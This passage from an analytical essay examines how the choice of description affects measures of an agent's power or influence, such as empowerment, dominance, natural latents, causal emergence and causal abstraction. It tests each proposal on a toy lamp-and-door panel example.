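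He supports this with a simple model of choice. A warm body occasionally passes a little heat to one of N parts of a cooler system, and for a while that part is warmer than the rest. This selects one of N alternatives and produces log₂ N bits of information, offset by an increase in entropy. But N is the number of parts whose energies count as large-scale variables. With eight parts, the choice produces 3 bits, but if someone measures the parts only in pairs, it produces 2.

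Even with a complete description, an experimenter who knows the laws can work out what would have happened if the agent's finger had pressed a different button, by overriding that part of the model and letting the rest run. The claim that a complete description leaves nothing to vary is therefore too strong. Rovelli himself points out that physical laws have the form "whenever this, then that", so they cover cases that never occur. But the experimenter has to choose which part to override. It could be the movement of the finger, the signal in the nerve or the thought that preceded it, and nothing in the physics identifies any of these as the action.

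### The ugly duckling and the grue emerald

Perhaps fingerprints don't matter because the four results at a dead panel are so similar. An evaluator could then count outcomes only when they differ enough, as people do when they say that a red car adds little to a blue one. This requires a measure of similarity, and Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem* shows that counting shared properties can't supply one.

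Suppose there are n objects and every possible group of them counts as a property, which gives 2ⁿ properties. Two objects share a property when both are in the group, and each of the other n − 2 objects may be in or out. Any two objects therefore share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as one swan is to another.

On the panel, n is 4, so any two outcomes share four properties. On-and-open and on-and-shut share "the lamp is on". On-and-open and off-and-shut share "the lamp is on if and only if the door is open". The theorem counts both properties equally. If only the four obvious properties count (on, off, open and shut), the first pair shares one and the second pair shares none.

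The ugly duckling theorem proves that similarity requires giving some properties more weight than others, but not that all weightings are equally good. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) weights each property by the length of the computer programs that produce it, with an adjustable "temperature". At low temperatures only the shortest program matters. At infinite temperature all programs count the same, and any two distinct objects are again equally similar. This approach is coherent, but program lengths depend on the choice of reference machine, as they do for universal intelligence.

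The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point about prediction. For some future time t, an object is *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. It is *bleen* if the colours are swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If finding a property in some emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds have it, then the emeralds examined so far support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about the emeralds that nobody examines before t.

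Goodman argues that the obvious objection to "grue", that it mentions a time and "green" doesn't, depends on which words come first. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Goodman thus shows that we can't tell from the form of a description which properties to project into the future. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats grue and the ugly duckling as two cases of one kind of relativity and proves a theorem that covers both.

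The grue problem also arises with the panel. Suppose the room is *matched* when the lamp is on and the door open, or the lamp is off and the door shut. "Lamp" and "matched" describe the room as fully as "lamp" and "door", and either pair can be defined from the other. Empowerment is 2 bits under both descriptions because the four possible outcomes are the same. But a side-effect penalty that counts how many variables change depends on which description is used. If the lamp starts off and the door shut, pressing on-and-shut changes only the lamp in the ordinary description but both variables in the new one. Pressing on-and-open changes both variables in the ordinary description but only the lamp in the new one.

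Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that Goodman's argument works only if the two vocabularies are perfectly symmetric. Other facts usually break the symmetry. An open door lets in a draught whether the lamp is on or off, so "door" appears in simple regularities that "matched" doesn't. Someone could preserve the symmetry by rewriting all of science in the new terms, but then the two versions are probably just different notations for the same facts, and nobody needs a reason to choose between them.

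This is a good answer to "matched", but it doesn't help with fingerprints. A description that includes fingerprints and one that omits them are both true, and they differ in how much they contain rather than in notation. No fact about draughts or door hinges settles whether the extra detail should count.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a short paper from February of that year, take the argument a step further back. David Abel also led the later work on plasticity. In their view, whether something is an agent at all depends on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that an observer makes before measuring anything. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each requires such a commitment:

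- *A boundary.* Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it.
- *Being the source of its actions.* A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't really act. To tell the cases apart, an observer needs a set of causal variables.
- *A goal.* A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if it wanted exactly that, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. An observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals.
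- *Adapting to what happens.* A fixed rule from inputs to outputs changes its output whenever its input changes, yet the rule itself never changes. An observer has to say which of these counts.

For the second condition they rely on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse on ice can go left or right to look for cheese. Experimenters can move the cheese, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. If the mouse learns about the change and then chooses differently, it passes the test. A thermostat fails because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process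 that designed it passes.

Which variable counts as a decision depends on which variables are in the model. Kenton and colleagues describe a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, their method labels the blueprint a decision and the correctness of the readings its goal. The method labels the thermometer the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the goal if the model instead omits the correctness of the readings.

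Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that one reasonable choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. The thermometer example doesn't show this, since all three models contain a decision. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has a better example. Kenton and colleagues' method requires special variables that represent how the ordinary ones work, and one can write essentially the same causal model with or without them. The method finds an agent only in the version that includes them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats this as a fault and avoids it by working with ordinary causal models, so some dependence on the description comes from a particular method and can be removed.

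Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Their examples make a strong case that an observer must commit to something. They are less convincing when they call the commitments arbitrary, because someone who counts the stick as part of a blind person's body has a reason for doing so.

### Relative but not arbitrary

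Velocity is also relative to a frame. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and be at rest relative to a seated passenger. Its speed in each frame is still a fact that anyone can measure, and a simple rule converts it from one frame to another. In the same way, 2 bits of empowerment, measured by lamp and door, is a fact about the panel that anyone can check.

The comparison with frames of reference is imperfect because we can calculate an agent's reachable set in a merged description from its reachable set in a detailed one, but not the reverse. It is still useful because physicists also look for quantities that are the same in all frames. For example, at everyday speeds, observers on a train and on the track agree about how fast a second train is approaching the first.

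One ordering of agents is similarly stable. Agent A *dominates* agent B if A's reachable set contains B's. If A dominates B in a detailed description, it also dominates B in every coarser description made by merging outcomes, because A can produce every detailed distribution that B can, and therefore every merged one.

An agent that dominates another also scores at least as high on the other measures. Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves that one reachable set contains another exactly when the first agent can imitate each of the second agent's actions by choosing at random among its own. The dominant agent can therefore do at least as well for any goal, so its goal-averaged power is at least as high for any distribution of goals. Its empowerment is also at least as high. When the dominant agent A imitates B, B's choice affects the outcome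 only through A's choice, so by the data-processing inequality the outcome carries no more information about B's choice than about A's.

Nasser also proves a converse. Suppose a reader translates outcomes into messages by some fixed rule, and each agent tries to convey an assigned message. If A's best chance of success is at least as high as B's for every such rule and every distribution of messages, then A dominates B.

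The guarantee holds for merging but not for splitting. If the description covers only the lamp and the door, the working panel dominates the dead one, because an agent at the working panel can press off-and-shut and leave the room as it was. If the description also includes fingerprints, neither panel dominates the other, because only an agent at the dead panel can leave a print on the on-and-open button while the room stays dark and shut. In an exact physical description, every action leaves its own trace and hardly any two agents would be comparable, so someone still has to choose the finest level of detail that counts.

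Dominance also leaves many pairs unranked in ordinary descriptions. Only the four-button panel can open the door and only the dimmer can produce a dim light, so neither dominates if the description includes brightness. Such gaps are expected given Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking by power predicts what agents will choose. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases where one agent's options contain only a relabelled copy of another's. For example, Dreamland contains a relabelled copy of everything outside it, but merging Dreamland's states into one removes that copy.

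Researchers often call a description of this kind an *ontology*. Measures can relate to it in three ways:

| Kind of measure | What someone must specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology-free | Nothing, and every description gives the same ranking | A measure on which all agents tie |
| Ontology-relative | One description | 2 bits of empowerment by lamp and door |
| Ontology-robust | A range of descriptions, all of which give the same ranking | Dominance in a chosen description and everything coarser |

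Methods other than dominance can also be robust. Halpern and Koller construct rules of inference that give the same answers under a chosen class of changes to the language and still assume independence by default. Such a class might allow replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" but not replacing "red" with "sparrow". They think the choice of language often carries information about the world, but that two robots with different sensors shouldn't have different expectations about how far away a tree is before either has observed anything.

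An evaluator can apply the same idea to empowerment by computing it under several descriptions and reporting only the comparisons that hold in all of them. In every row of the table of panels, the working panel scores at least as high as the four-button dead panel. It scores higher than the eight-button dead panel in the first three rows but lower in the fourth, so that comparison is robust only if the evaluator can justify leaving out the fingerprints.

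## Proposals for choosing the description on principle

An evaluator who wants to leave out the fingerprints needs a reason that also applies to other cases. Two possible rules have problems. Weighting descriptions by program length makes the result depend on the reference machine, and Carter's physical grid gives the most weight to whatever takes up the most space and time. Six other proposals can be tested on the working panel with four buttons and the dead panel with eight, which does nothing but hold fingerprints. A good rule should rank the working panel higher without making an exception for fingerprints.

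### The agent's own sensors

Empowerment already counts two outcomes as different only if the agent's sensors can tell them apart, so someone who can see the lamp and the door but not the prints has more empowerment at the working panel. This rule gives the right ranking without requiring anyone to decide which outcomes matter.

But it can fail when the agent gains a new sensor. If the agent gets an ultraviolet torch that reveals the prints, the dead panel scores higher than the working one. Some new sensors don't change the score. For example, when the box on Klyubin and colleagues' grid was immovable, sensing its position didn't change the agent's empowerment anywhere on the grid.

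The agent may not need the torch. Most bodies have some sense of where their limbs are, and an agent that can feel which button its finger is on gets a different reading from each button of the dead panel. That makes 3 bits even without prints. A designer who leaves out the body's sensors, much as Ji and colleagues did when they gave their classifier only the ball's position, is choosing the description.

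Empowerment also leaves out effects the agent never senses, such as those of a letter it posts, and this is a more serious problem for safety. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same effect, so that its empowerment falls to zero. This gives an animal a reason to avoid predators, but it also means that the explosion doesn't count toward the empowerment of someone who plants a bomb and dies before it goes off.

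Klyubin and colleagues wanted a quantity that an animal or a robot could calculate for itself, and an agent can't base its choices on something it can't detect. That is a good reason to use the agent's own sensors when the measure is a guide for the agent. But an evaluator cares about the explosion whether or not the agent can detect it. The evaluator could use their own sensors instead, but then a forensic scientist and a passer-by would rank the two panels differently.

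### Concepts that different observers would share

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, expects many kinds of mind to settle on roughly the same high-level concepts, which he calls *natural abstractions*. If he is right, an evaluator could count the differences those concepts capture.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which one observer's concept must be available to another. A *latent* is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Given two observables, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

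- *Mediation.* For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy.* X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately natural over two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other.

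Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If hers is natural, it can be computed from either observable, and Bob's latent must contain all the information the observables share, because it satisfies mediation. The converse holds because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation trivially. Alice's latent must then be computable from each observable alone, which is redundancy. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

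The theorems also hold approximately. Suppose all biases of a coin are equally likely, and someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000. Anyone who sees the second batch can nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first, with about 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

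To apply this to the panels, suppose the observables are pictures from two cameras at opposite ends of the room. If both cameras show the lamp and the door but only one is sharp enough to show the prints, the natural latent covers only the lamp and the door, and the dead panel scores 0. If both cameras show the prints, the lamp and the door alone no longer satisfy mediation, because the pictures also share information about the prints. The natural latent then includes the prints, and the dead panel scores 3 bits. The same happens if the observables are the panel today and the panel tomorrow, since a print lasts overnight.

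The rule does better with the exact physical description that gave every agent log₂ k bits. The traces of a button press soon spread over so many molecules that no two separate parts of the room would each reveal which button was pressed, so the rule would presumably exclude those traces.

The main objection is that the theorems assume Alice and Bob already agree about the observables and about how to divide them in two. The camera example shows how much depends on that division. A natural latent may also not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined from either observable alone and the two observables are independent given that quantity.

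Wentworth and Lorell can reply that agreeing on observables is much easier than agreeing on concepts, and that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn words from a few examples, engineers can merge separately trained neural networks, and different networks often represent things in similar ways. This is decent evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show that the shared concepts satisfy the two conditions. The 2025 paper is purely theoretical, and there seem to be no published experiments from 2025 or 2026 that test this. Convergence also wouldn't settle which concepts matter, since everyone in the room might agree that there is a print on the third button even if the print is unimportant.

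### The scale at which causes are most informative

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, proposes describing a system at the scale with the most *effective information*. This is the mutual information between the system's current state and its next one when an experimenter sets the current state to each possible state equally often.

Hoel's example has eight states. From any of the first seven, the system jumps to one of those seven at random, and it never leaves the eighth. Setting all eight equally often makes all eight equally likely at the next step, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the starting state still has 7/8 × log₂ 7 ≈ 2.46 bits of uncertainty on average, so the effective information is about 0.54 bits. Merging the first seven states into one gives a system with two states that always stays where it is, so the effective information rises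 to 1 bit. Hoel calls such a gain *causal emergence*.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the gain comes from changing how often each state is set, since merging outcomes can't add information. Setting the eight original states equally often puts the system in the merged state seven times in eight, but the second calculation puts it there only half the time. If the second calculation also uses seven times in eight, it gives 0.54 bits and the gain disappears.

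Hoel, in *A primer on causal emergence*, calls this criticism a misunderstanding. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, defend equal interventions at each scale by comparing them to a randomised trial. Someone testing a light switch compares up with down, and doesn't weight the two positions by the number of atoms involved. I think this fairly describes how people run experiments, but the rule is partly circular as a way of choosing a description, because the description determines the interventions, which then help determine which description is chosen.

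The rule also ranks the panels in the wrong order. Each of the eight dead buttons leaves a print in its own place, so a description that includes the prints has 3 bits of effective information, and one that leaves them out has none. An evaluator who follows the rule will include the prints and rank the dead panel above the working one. This follows from the measure's design, since Hoel wants it to reward fine control, as causal specificity did with the radio's dial. Hoel adds that as researchers consider more kinds of description, the best score can approach the capacity of the underlying channel. For the panels, that capacity is empowerment with every detail included.

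Hoel (2025) revises the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. The new score measures how reliably each state leads to a single next state and how rarely different states lead to the same one. It equals the old score divided by that score's maximum, log₂ n, so it runs from 0 to 1. The eight-state system scores 0.18 in full detail and 1 after merging. Hoel also keeps every scale that improves on the more detailed ones leading up to it, instead of looking for one best scale. Jansma and Hoel extend the search to all possible ways of merging states, which number 4,140 for a system of eight. In one six-state system, grouping the states into suitable pairs raised the score from 0.63 to 0.84, while a different grouping into three lowered it to 0.13.

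According to Hoel, the new score can show gains even when the interventions at the two scales match. In the eight-state system, it rises from 0.18 to 0.54 when the merged state gets its seven-eighths share of the interventions. But the information is 0.54 bits at both scales, and the score rises only because the revised formula divides it by 3 for the original description and by 1 for the merged one. The merged description is therefore more efficient, but it gives no more information about what will happen next.

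The revision doesn't help with the panels either, because the working panel and the dead panel with prints both get a perfect score of 1. More generally, no merged description can score higher than the most detailed one if every exact state leads to its own unique successor, as in reversible physics. Hoel accepts this but replies that such certainty would require a model of the whole universe, which nobody could intervene on from outside.

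Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make two further criticisms of the original theory. First, a merged state may contain states with very different effects, so "set the system to the merged state" is ambiguous. Hoel's method resolves this by averaging over the states, which seems arbitrary. Second, merging states and then running the system can give a different answer from running it and then merging.

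A system with three states shows the second problem. State a leads to b, b leads to c, and c leads back to itself. If we merge a and b and average over them, the system has a one in two chance of staying in the merged state for one step, and so a one in four chance of staying for two. But in the detailed system, it reaches c within two steps from either a or b, so the true chance is zero. In the 2025 revision, Hoel discards descriptions that conflict with the detailed dynamics in ways like this. Jansma and Hoel drop that check because, they say, it made no significant difference, though they don't show the comparison. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later work on the theory also requires merged states to predict the detailed ones to a chosen accuracy.

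Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the original theory reveals no new causal power at the larger scale, since "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". Anyone who intervenes on the merged system also intervenes on its parts. This needn't bother an evaluator, who only wants a useful description. But Dewhurst also says that people merge states when they are happy to treat the outcomes as equivalent, for whatever reason. A high score shows that the merged system is predictable, but not that those outcomes should have counted as equivalent.

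### Criteria for good causal variables

*A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* recounts the philosopher James Woodward's 2016 argument that choosing variables is a scientific problem and not just a question about which properties are natural. Woodward offers several criteria instead of a single formula. It should be clear what setting a variable to a value means, and each variable should be changeable without changing the others. The variables should have few causal links between them, and those links should hold in a wide range of circumstances. People should be able to measure and manipulate the variables in practice.

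*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* examines the idea that a variable can serve as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Total cholesterol fails this test in a study of heart disease, because a total of 200 might be 150 of LDL and 50 of HDL, or 120 and 80, and these carry different risks. The forum post *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* adds that whether a variable passes depends on the effect being studied. Total cholesterol could be a good variable for another disease that depended only on the total.

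The same test counts against describing the room only as "matched" or not. If the lamp is off and the door is open, someone can make the room match by turning on the lamp or by shutting the door, but only shutting the door stops the draught.

Work on *causal abstraction* makes the idea precise. It starts with a detailed causal model, a simpler one, and a rule for translating the detailed model's states and interventions into the simpler model's. The simpler model is acceptable if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simpler model. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (2022) credits the first definition to Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, who required this match only for a chosen set of interventions.

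In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern show that this definition is too weak, because two unrelated models can count as versions of each other if the background conditions have the right probabilities. They therefore require the translation to work whatever those probabilities are in the detailed model. Their *strong* version also requires that the simpler model allow every intervention on its variables that has a counterpart in the detailed one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives more examples of translations that the weak definition wrongly allows, such as ones that swap equally probable values for no causal reason.

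Total cholesterol remains a problem for most of these definitions. Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* that the definitions fail when detailed interventions with different effects translate into the same simple intervention, and develop a new kind of abstraction for such cases. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the strong version as the ordinary case and connects it to dividing the detailed model's variables into groups.

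These tests justify merging the nine shutdown messages, provided nothing else in the model depends on which message appears. But they don't settle which panel ranks higher, because they allow both leaving out the prints and including them, and the working panel comes out ahead in one description and the dead panel in the other. The prints can be left out if nothing else depends on them. They can also be included, because people can wipe, plant and photograph a print without touching the lamp, and a print stays where it is.

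Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, makes this complaint about Woodward's earlier account of explanation, arguing that because it does not effectively constrain the variables, it either fails to favour high-level explanations or favours them too much. Woodward answers that the choice depends on the aim of the inquiry, but that once the aim is clear, it is a matter of fact which variables serve it. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* appeals instead to the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. On that approach, an evaluator who has no fingerprint powder has a reason to leave out the prints, but no longer has that reason after buying some.

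### What people have a stake in

The obvious reason to ignore the fingerprints is that hardly anyone cares about them. An evaluator can turn this into a rule by listing the people whose interests count and treating two outcomes as different only if the difference matters to at least one person on the list. The evaluator then publishes the list along with the score.

The working panel ranks higher for a tenant who cares about light and privacy. If the police are looking for whoever touched the third button, the fingerprints matter too, so the dead panel does give the agent some influence over what happens to people. The rule also covers the letter and the bomb, whose effects the agent never senses, and it explains why a customer would score Song and colleagues' error messages differently from an operator worried about hacking.

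The rule has to take later consequences into account, because some differences matter only for what they lead to. A fingerprint matters because it can lead to a conviction, and a password matters because of what it unlocks. But almost anything an agent does will eventually change something people care about, if only by slightly altering the weather. The evaluator therefore has to decide how far ahead to look and how predictable a consequence must be to count.

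Once the list is fixed, the score is a fact that people with different values can check, but the choice of list depends on their values. A photographer who needs exact brightness would rank the dimmer above the four-button panel, while the first tenant would rank the panel higher. An evaluator who calls one device more powerful is therefore taking an ethical position on whose concerns count, as Rommeswinkel argued about freedom.

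The list may also be incomplete. Sugden's worry about original ways of life applies to machines, since a machine could gain influence in a way nobody thought to list. A machine could also change what people care about, as the closing of the medical schools changed Bob's preferences. An evaluator can reduce both problems by listing general means, such as money, access and trust, and by using the interests people had before the machine arrived. These precautions are incomplete because somebody still has to think of the general means.

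Listing interests doesn't determine how much each one matters, either. An evaluator who wants a lock on the fire exit to count for more than a choice of lamp colours needs to weight the outcomes, as attainable utility does, and choosing the weights requires more value judgements.

### Rankings that hold under several descriptions

The remaining proposal is to generalize the comparison across the table of panels into a rule. Under this rule, agent A has more influence than agent B only if A scores at least as high in every description in a chosen class and higher in at least one.

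Including descriptions that are too coarse is safer than including ones that are too fine. All agents tie under "something happened", so adding it can't change which agent ranks higher, whereas adding the description with fingerprints overturned a ranking. Including that description also puts the dead panel with eight buttons above the one with four, although neither panel does anything.

The other proposals can help to choose the class. The causal criteria can rule out descriptions with variables that nobody could set unambiguously. After that, each distinction must matter to somebody. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that one could be based on how well a frame helps to predict and explain what a system does. Predictive power is a useful extra test, but it isn't enough, because someone who can predict exactly where an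 agent will leave its fingerprints may still have no reason to care where they are.

When the descriptions disagree, the evaluator can report which distinction causes the disagreement. Without the fingerprints, for example, the dimmer ranks above the working panel only if brightness counts. People can then argue about whether brightness should count, which is more productive than arguing about a number. Averaging the scores would produce a complete ranking, but it requires a weight for each description, and those weights would need defending just as the choice of a single description would.

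A ranking can be robust to one choice and sensitive to another. For the eight-state system, the gain in Hoel's revised score holds under both ways of setting the merged states, but the gain measured in bits holds under only one. The descriptions in a class may also share an omission. If they all leave out influence over people, a very persuasive machine may appear to have hardly any power in every one. The best protection is to publish the class and let critics add to it, provided they say who has a stake in the new distinction, because a ranking that still holds after hostile additions is more credible than one that holds only in descriptions its author picked.

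| Proposal | What it assumes | What it can rank | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's sensors | A fixed set of sensors | Situations, from the agent's point of view | New sensors, body sensors and unseen effects |
| Natural latents | Agreement on two observables | Agents, by effects that both observables reveal | No natural latent exists, or both observables reveal trivia |
| Most informative scale | Known dynamics and a choice of interventions | Descriptions of one system | Reliable but trivial traces count in full |
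| Causal criteria | A causal model and an aim | Better and worse variables | Acceptable descriptions disagree |
| Stakes | A list of people and interests | Agents, relative to that list | Unforeseen or disputed interests |
| Several descriptions | A class of descriptions | Pairs on which the class agrees | The class is too detailed or shares an omission |
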